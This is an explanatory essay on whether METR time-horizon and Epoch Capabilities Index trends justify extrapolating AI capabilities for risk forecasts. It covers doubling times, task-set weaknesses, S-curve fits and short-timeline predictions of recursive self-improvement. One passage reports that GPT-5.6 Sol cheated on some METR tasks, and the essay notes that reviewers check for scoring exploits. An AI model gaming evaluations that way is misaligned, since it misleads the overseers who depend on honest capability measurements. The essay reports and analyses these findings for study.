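# Extrapolating AI capability trends or doubting them by default: which should inform judgements of AI risk

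## What are capability trends, and what does each side propose to do with them?

An AI capability trend is a series of measurements of how well AI systems perform over months or years, together with a curve fitted to them. Most of the measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems that a computer can mark automatically. Benchmarks let researchers compare a model from this month with one from three years ago. The trends that attract most attention follow frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. Nearly all of these models come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

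Some forecasters extrapolate capability trends, extending them past the last measurement, to estimate when AI systems might become able to do dangerous things, such as designing weapons or running AI research without human help. Critics answer that the trends provide little evidence about any of this and that doubt is the proper starting point. The disagreement is partly about statistics and partly about which side has the burden of proof.

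### Doubling times and logarithmic plots

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its speed is usually given as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months multiplies by 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so a doubling time of seven months gives 2^1.71, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, while a doubling time of four months gives 2^3, or eightfold growth. After three years, the slower process has grown about 35-fold and the faster one 512-fold. Both doubling times appear in the debate about AI, and which one an analyst gets depends largely on which years of data they fit.

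Exponential growth is hard to read on an ordinary chart because the curve looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Analysts therefore prefer a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the gap between one minute and ten minutes is as wide as the gap between ten minutes and a hundred. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. A straight line is easy to extend, which explains much of these plots' popularity and some of the suspicion about them.

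A straight line is only one of the shapes that could fit the data. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, as the case count in an epidemic does once few people remain to infect. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic plot.

### The two most used curves

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes the best-known series. It tracks each model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which the model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time, or fail at it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

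The second series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI introduced in October 2025 because models kept reaching the maximum scores on single benchmarks. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and combines each model's results on at least four of them into one number.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126.2 |
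| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 141.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 155.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | no value |

The first four horizons come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January using a larger set of tasks. METR corrected an error in its statistical method that March, so figures may differ slightly between editions. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling on average every four and a half months.

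The last two rows are less reliable than the others. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the four-month pace. It is so wide because METR had few very long tasks, and the best models were solving most of the tasks it had. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate used. At 80% instead of 50%, the same model's horizon falls to about four hours.

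METR published a further round of evaluations in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added far longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

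Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI, by contrast, has risen linearly, by 14 points a year since September 2024. In that month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that training gained only 6 points a year. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in the autumn of 2026. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. OpenAI also keeps an internal version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

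A straight-line rise in ECI can correspond to repeated doublings of the time horizon because ECI, which Epoch AI calls "an abstract number", has no natural unit. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% time horizon has come with a rise of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, that implies 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to the pace in METR's recent data. The match is loose for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have ECI values within a tenth of a point of each other, but Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is one and a half times as long.

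### The case for extending the curve

Those who hold the strong form of the case for extrapolation take the trend line as their central forecast. Unless somebody can point to a specific reason for it to bend, they expect it to continue, and they read off the date when it crosses whatever level matters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, leans this way when it calls METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this remark in order to dispute the graph's standing.

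*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the fullest argument for the strong form. Alexander grants that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that this fact alone doesn't let us predict when. Somebody who understands the process can calculate when it will reach a limit, and anyone else should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process about which nothing else is known will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has run for *s* years has a probability of *s*/(*s* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. Alexander counts about seven years of rapid AI progress, starting in 2019, so the median expectation is seven more years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. He concludes that anyone who says the trend will stop short of some frightening level must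 provide either a model of the limits or a reason to set Lindy's law aside.

The answer depends on the starting date. Alexander himself says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and the ECI's slope changed in September 2024. Counting from then gives a run of about two years, which raises the chance of another change within the next two years from 22% to 50%, though that change could be a speed-up.

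In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that capabilities there were advancing at very roughly twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a "naive extrapolation" from that finding may leave less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing human researchers. He added that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could appear.

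In the weak form, the curve is one input among several, and the forecast has a wide margin of error. Cotra's January 2026 forecast is an example. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had recently sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she judged that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

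Wide error bars do not make a forecast reassuring, since even Cotra's 20th percentile meant that the horizon would triple within a year. METR's view has been closer to the weak form from the beginning. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the article that introduced the measure, it wrote that capabilities were rising very rapidly "in some sense" and that the link to real-world impact was unclear.

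### Three positions that pass for scepticism

People who distrust these extrapolations often sound alike, but they hold at least three different views, and the views lead to different forecasts.

One way to doubt the trends is to suspend judgement, and Gregory Lewis (2026) gives a precise reason for doing so in *General capability*. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each added unit means the same amount of improvement, as each added degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, and that actual progress could look quite unlike the trend in any score. This view supports either no forecast or one broad enough to include both a stall and explosive progress. Someone who holds it consistently cannot tell the public that dangerous systems are far off, since that claim needs the missing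 scale as much as the claim that they are near.

Expecting a levelling off is a much bolder position, because it is itself a forecast: the data will turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues for it with what he calls the trillion pound baby fallacy. A baby may double its weight in its first months, and nobody concludes that it will go on doubling until it leaves for college. He names several things that could stop the doubling of time horizons:

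- shortages of energy or chips;
- developers who tune their models to the tests;
- problems where no program can check the answer, so that the methods behind the recent gains in coding and mathematics stop working.

Marcus and Alexander both hold that the growth will end, and Marcus doesn't say when it will slow or at what level it will stop, so their positions are closer than their tone suggests. Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software is a narrow field, but these objections concern what METR measures and would apply even if the trend continued for another decade. He did make one guess that others can check, which is that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online jobs.

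Others want further evidence before anyone acts on the curves, either of what causes the trend or of effects outside the tests. Naam, one of this group, grants that the benchmark curves may be "narrowly correct" about benchmarks, but asks forecasters to look at records of how AI performs on actual work inside the companies that build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an early record of this kind, estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The essayist Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who regard AI as a normal technology, himself included, prefer to look at market indicators.

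The demand for evidence is a rule about when to act, not a forecast, and its practical effect depends on what happens in the meantime and on who holds the evidence. The companies hold most of the evidence about causes. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Naam sharply criticises Anthropic for the redactions, and he notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Someone who waits for the causes to become clear may therefore wait a long time, whether or not the trend is real.

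### Why the dispute bears on risk

The choice between these views matters because it changes the estimate of how much time is left to prepare, though a long time horizon is not dangerous in itself. If the horizon was 16 hours in the spring of 2026, it would have to grow tenfold, or double 3.3 times, before models might handle tasks that take a person a working month, about 160 hours. That would take 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, or 28 and 49 months respectively. On Marcus's view, present methods may never reach that level, and on Lewis's view, the calculation is meaningless.

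New laws, independent audits and better security against misuse all take years to put in place, so a wrong forecast in either direction does harm. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some of the shortest estimates circulating in November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would fall. Mother Jones reports that most people in the same circle think such extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months, and that many of the premises behind them remain hotly contested.

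## Do the curves measure a real quantity?

METR calculates time horizons from a large table of passes and failures rather than observing them directly. The result depends on how long METR's human testers took, which tasks are in the set, and what curve METR fits to the results. The ECI is calculated in a similar way but has fewer ties to anything outside the tests. How far either number can support a forecast depends on how much it would change if these choices were different.

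### From timed humans to a trend line

METR starts by measuring how long each task takes a person. Its original paper used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips took eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years of experience made over 800 timed attempts. Of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours counts as a 60-minute task. If a task has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

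The AI models then get the same instructions and tools. According to METR's current description, each model makes six independent attempts at every task, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Reviewers also check for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

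*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the human time for that task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

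Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 4. The odds fall fourfold each time the task gets four times longer, so β is 1, and *h* is 60 minutes. The same curve gives the model an 11% chance of passing an eight-hour task. These numbers are close to the ones METR's paper reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes.

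The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. METR's original regression, on models from 2019 to early 2025, gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

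The method does not use release dates until the final plot, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so the logistic curve does not create the exponential trend. If models had stopped improving in 2023, the same method would have produced a flat line.

### How few tasks carry the newest values

METR's task set has the fewest tasks at the lengths that test the best current models. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had timed humans on only five of those 31. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the estimated range for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could say whether that winter's apparent acceleration was real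 or a statistical artefact.

A shortage of tasks at some lengths had already caused trouble in 2025, when the leading models were moving through the range from one to four hours, where the original suite had 14 tasks. Critics noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was just under an hour. It had failed all of the roughly six tasks between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and those failures lowered the whole curve. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can change a horizon substantially, and a developer could gain them by training its models on similar exercises, without improving the models more broadly.

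METR has largely conceded the point about numbers. One of the paper's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made as few tasks as it could while still getting acceptable error bars. Thomas Kwa, another main author, writes in a note for METR that he has "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

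A March 2026 re-analysis by Alexander Barry (METR, 2026) tested how much different choices affected the results. Opus 4.6 was the model most sensitive to them because its headline horizon of 12 hours was closest to the upper end of the task set.

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes | down by up to 35% |
| Leave out tasks that are public | down 40%, to about 7 hours |
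| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | down 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in the human times | down 25–40%, very uncertain |
| Mark every task under 15 minutes as passed | down 25%, to 9 hours |

The last row is the strangest, because raising Opus 4.6's results on easy tasks to perfect marks lowers its score. Under the logistic curve, failure on a very short task is almost impossible. When such failures happen, the fitted curve becomes shallower and extends further into long task lengths, where there are hardly any tasks to constrain it.

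Nearly all of these changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours was probably too high. The effect on a forecast is modest. When Barry removed the public tasks and corrected for noise, the estimate fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, 1.2 doublings below the headline figure. At one doubling every four months, that shifts the forecast by less than five months.

The problem became much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. The model cheated on some tasks. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. If METR discards those attempts, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, and the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. The lowest and highest estimates come from the same runs, and they are at least 4.6 doublings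 apart, or a year and a half of progress at the four-month pace.

METR called none of the three robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but a judgement based partly on the trend can't also be new evidence for it. The full title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

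### Whose working hours?

The vertical axis is in human time, so the results depend a good deal on the people who were timed. Nathan Witkin, in an essay in Transformer, considers this the method's worst fault. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional networks. For each of the longer tasks in the first suite, it had times from about three successful attempts, often by the same few people. It paid testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most testers made more money by working slowly.

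The pay scheme gave people a motive to dawdle, but it doesn't show how much they did. Witkin's stronger evidence comes from METR's own paper. On a small set of real repairs to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR did not comment before the essay came out, but it accepts the underlying point in its description of the method, where it warns that the human times are probably longer than a professional who knows the project would need. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. A five-hour horizon might therefore correspond to an hour or less of an insider's work.

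METR argues that an error of this kind shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. If every human time is ten times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. An expert can hardly be faster than a contractor at a one-minute task, but may be much faster at one that takes a contractor eight hours, so more accurate timing would reduce the times for long tasks the most and lengthen the estimated doubling time.

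He is right about the direction of the effect. To estimate its size, suppose experts need the full minute for the one-minute task but only a fifth of the time for the eight-hour one. The distance between the two tasks then shrinks from 8.9 doublings to 6.6, and a doubling time of seven months becomes nine and a half. The trend continues, but considerably more slowly, and if the compression is even along the logarithmic axis, the line stays straight.

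Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals don't account for errors in the human times, and Barry's re-analysis confirms this. Barry estimates that 80% of single human times fall within a factor of about three of the true value, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Kwa answers that such errors hardly affect the long-run slope, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. A twofold error at one end adds or removes only one doubling.

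Over a short period, the same error matters far more. Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so a systematic error in those estimates could mislead METR about the acceleration in 2025. In the two-model example above, if the long tasks take half as long as METR assumes, Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 160 minutes and the doubling time rises from 3.7 to 6.4 months, close to the older pace of seven months.

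The choice of tasks has a similar effect. When METR moved to the larger suite, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models released since 2024. Part of the change came from two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 remained seven months, although METR had not retested the oldest models.

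Witkin's remaining worry is that models may have seen the answers in training, since about a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions. Barry tested this by leaving out the tasks that METR counts as public, about 15% of the current suite, and most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks.

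### Half the time, or half the tasks?

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have questioned the 50% bar as well as what the axis means. A contractor who failed half of all jobs wouldn't keep the contract, and Kwa agrees that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The fitted curve can be used to calculate the horizon at any success rate *p*, which is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). If the example model has a 50% horizon of one hour and β equals 1, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes and its 99% horizon is 36 seconds.

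The 36-second figure shouldn't be taken seriously. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR's data therefore can't show when AI systems will be highly reliable.

METR points out that the trend is almost the same at 50% and 80%, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days in the original paper, but this is weaker support than it appears. If β were the same for every model, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both trends would have the same doubling time. METR fits β separately for each model, but Kwa acknowledges that a curve with only two parameters cannot give independent estimates at both levels.

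In the newer data, the 50% horizon has grown faster than the 80% horizon, which would suggest that reliability is lagging, but the difference may come mostly from a few failures on trivial tasks and how they affect the logistic curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was four times its 80% horizon. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 12 hours, and Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth as long. When Barry marked all the short tasks as passed, the 50% horizon became 9 hours and the 80% horizon a little over 2 hours, which brought the ratio back to about four.

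A 50% success rate can mean that a model reliably passes some tasks and reliably fails others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon as METR then measured it, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the whole data set. There, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task are all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

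The horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and much less how often it makes mistakes. This weakens the objection that the bar is too low, since a model with a two-hour horizon already does many two-hour tasks reliably. It also makes the average less useful to someone worried about a particular dangerous task, who needs to know whether the model can do that task.

### Is every tenfold step the same size?

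The time humans take on a task is a useful axis only if it tracks how hard the task is for AI. It does within METR's suite, where the original paper found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate. Elsewhere the relationship can be weak. Kwa reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that in one OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed.

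Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, examined the link more closely in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. They dropped that assumption and fitted two alternatives:

- One replaces the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but never falls.
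- The other also gives every task its own difficulty, estimated from which models solve it, and allows for the fact that related tasks and repeated attempts tend to turn out alike.

They then tested how well each version predicted results on task families that had not been used to fit it. Both beat the best version of METR's curve on all 12 measures, though with wide margins of error for most individual models.

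In the new fits, the difficulty of the suite's tasks for AI models rises steadily with the time humans need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold steps. The correction matters most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

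Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. Their second model gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't refer to minutes. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's line thus tracks something stable in the pattern of passes and failures, though its label in minutes and hours is less secure.

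Their analysis assumes that the tasks are representative and the human times well measured, so it does not answer Witkin's objections. It also has no data on tasks longer than 30 hours. If week-long tasks were barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a small gain in ability could raise horizons from a day to a week. If they were much harder, even a large gain would barely raise horizons.

### One score from many benchmarks

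The ECI dispenses with human time altogether. Epoch AI builds it with item response theory, the statistical method that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that together best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they share only one benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on a medium test, and a new model scores 88% on that test and 50% on a hard one. With a slope of 1, the old model's 50% places it level with the medium test. The new model's 88% places it 2 units higher, because the natural logarithm of 88/12 is about 2. Its 50% on the hard test places that test at the same level as the new model, 2 units above the medium test. The hard test can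 then be used to compare models that score close to 100% on the medium one.

The numbers are a convention. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every prediction the same. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The logistic formula also determines how much each gain counts. At a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 60% on a test counts as 0.4 units, and one from 90% to 95% counts as almost 0.75. This weighting is defensible because the second gain halves the remaining errors, but it is a choice, and it makes the index sensitive to faulty questions in tests that the best models have nearly mastered.

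METR's formula has the same structure as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of *C* and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans in place of *D*. A time horizon is in effect an ability score that METR has exponentiated to convert it into minutes. The same gains can therefore appear as a straight line on the ECI and as exponential growth in time horizons.

### What a change of scale leaves standing

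The previous section's table shows how much the description of progress depends on the unit. The table below gives the average gain per month between successive models.

| Period | Minutes of horizon | Doublings of horizon | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23 months) | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (6 months) | 26 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (6 months) | 84 | 0.29 | 0.8 |

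Between the second period and the third, progress more than tripled in speed when measured in minutes, held steady in doublings, and slowed in ECI points. Some of this difference is noise, because the figure for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain, and the ECI also draws on different tests. But the first two columns would disagree even with perfect measurements, because they describe the same horizons in different units. So Gregory Lewis is right that "exponential" means little without an agreed scale, and the same is true of "accelerating". METR's finding in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate has a definite meaning only if the unit is specified.

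Several useful conclusions don't depend on the scale, though. Relabelling the axis doesn't change the order of the models on a given set of tests or the date on which a model first reached a fixed level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks in February 2025, whether the chart shows minutes, logarithms or ability scores. Questions about risk are usually about dates of this kind, when a system will first be able to do a particular thing.

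Two sets of tests can still rank models differently. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are level on the ECI, for example, but far apart in time horizon. No choice of scale will settle this, because the disagreement is about what to measure.

A sudden change of pace also depends less on the choice of scale than a gentle curve does, because smoothly rescaling a measure can bend a straight trend line but can't put a corner in it at a particular date. The ECI's slope changed in 2024, and METR's time horizons have also doubled faster since that year than over the whole period since 2019. The two measures are built from largely different tests, so something probably did change then, though the size of the change depends on the unit.

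To predict future dates, a forecaster has to choose the axis on which the trend line should be straight. From February to August 2025, the leading horizon rose from 60 to 214 minutes. A straight line in minutes would have reached 12 hours around April 2027, while a straight line in doublings reaches it in early 2026, when Opus 4.6 arrived with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. This one success proves little, because the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would have fitted the line in minutes about as well. The longer record is better evidence. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear one. The case for extending the line on a logarithmic axis rests on that record, which covers only the lengths of task that METR has been able to test.

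## Can the data show whether growth will continue or level off?

Even committed extrapolators accept that exponential growth in AI capabilities must end at some point, but they disagree with sceptics about whether past measurements can show the end coming. If growth follows an S-curve, past measurements mostly can't show this, because an S-curve stays close to an exponential until it has covered much of the distance to its ceiling, and METR's error bars are wide enough to hide the difference.

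### How late the bend shows

Let *x* be a time horizon that grows exponentially, and let *y* be one that starts out the same but has a ceiling *L*. A logistic curve then has the form

*y* = *x* / (1 + *x*/*L*)

which rearranges to

*y*/*x* = 1 − *y*/*L*

The S-curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, at half it is 50% below (one doubling), and at three quarters it is 75% below (two doublings).

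METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and are wider for recent models. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, or 2.7 doublings. The table below shows what this uncertainty means for a forecaster. It assumes that, without a ceiling, the horizon would be 16 hours today and double every four months.

| Ceiling | Today | In 8 months | In 16 months | In 24 months |
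|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 15.9 | 62 | 227 | 677 |
| A working month (160 hours) | 14.5 | 46 | 98 | 138 |
| A working week (40 hours) | 11.4 | 25 | 35 | 38 |

All four values for today fit inside the Mythos interval, but the forecasts for two years ahead differ by a factor of 27. A low ceiling would soon show in the data, though. If it were 40 hours, the exponential forecast would be 2.6 times the actual horizon within eight months and more than seven times within sixteen. Time horizons give almost no warning of a levelling off, but they can confirm one within about a year of the curve's midpoint, provided METR has enough long tasks.

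METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. The first is that it has seen no sign of slowing. This is weak evidence against a ceiling, because a logistic curve would show no sign of slowing in the first tenth of its range either. The lack of slowing rules out only a ceiling close to present levels. The second, better reason is that when all the data come from the left-hand side of the curve, small differences in the scores lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. But an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so this is also a reason not to treat a good exponential fit as evidence that no ceiling exists.

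### The Wharton S-curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted curves with ceilings to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

The paper's simpler curve is a single logistic in calendar time. Its inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so doubling the horizon on that date gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. METR's scores at the time were 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 that August. A straight line between them gives about 108 minutes in early June, and therefore a ceiling near 3.6 hours.

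Their other curve splits the horizon into two parts that multiply:

horizon = γ₁ · *b* · (1 + γ₂ · *r*)

Here *b* is the ability of the base language model, and *r* is what reasoning training adds, which is zero for models without it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Each part follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point at 21 November 2024 for *b* and 6 June 2026 for *r*. On this account, base models were already levelling off when reasoning training was introduced and kept the total growing, and growth will stop once reasoning levels off too, unless another breakthrough of similar size replaces it.

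Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model. If several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together, the product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and is flat after the last. Staggered technologies can therefore produce a long exponential run that still ends. The theorem doesn't determine when it ends, because the dates come from fitting the model to data. Growth in the simplified version is fastest at the beginning, whereas METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this speed-up only because reasoning switches on partway through.

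By the paper's measure, the simple S-curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential, with a typical miss of about 5 minutes compared with 18. The measure is squared error in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 20%, or 27 minutes, adds about 750 to the squared error, while missing GPT-4's entire horizon of about four minutes adds only 16. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold miss counts the same for any model. The S-curve was therefore in effect fitted to the last year or so of data, and over so short a period almost any smooth curve looks straight.

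The paper concedes much of this. It calls the comparison of fits unfair, notes that its curves have more free parameters and that it tested them only on the data used to fit them, and accepts that continued exponential growth is plausible. Its stated purpose was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

### What the next models scored

Later scores were above the simple curve's ceiling of 3.6 hours. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so it still included a plateau at 3.6 hours. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint, at about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview in May, at 16 hours or more. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the paper first in a mock hall of fame of wrongly predicted S-curves.

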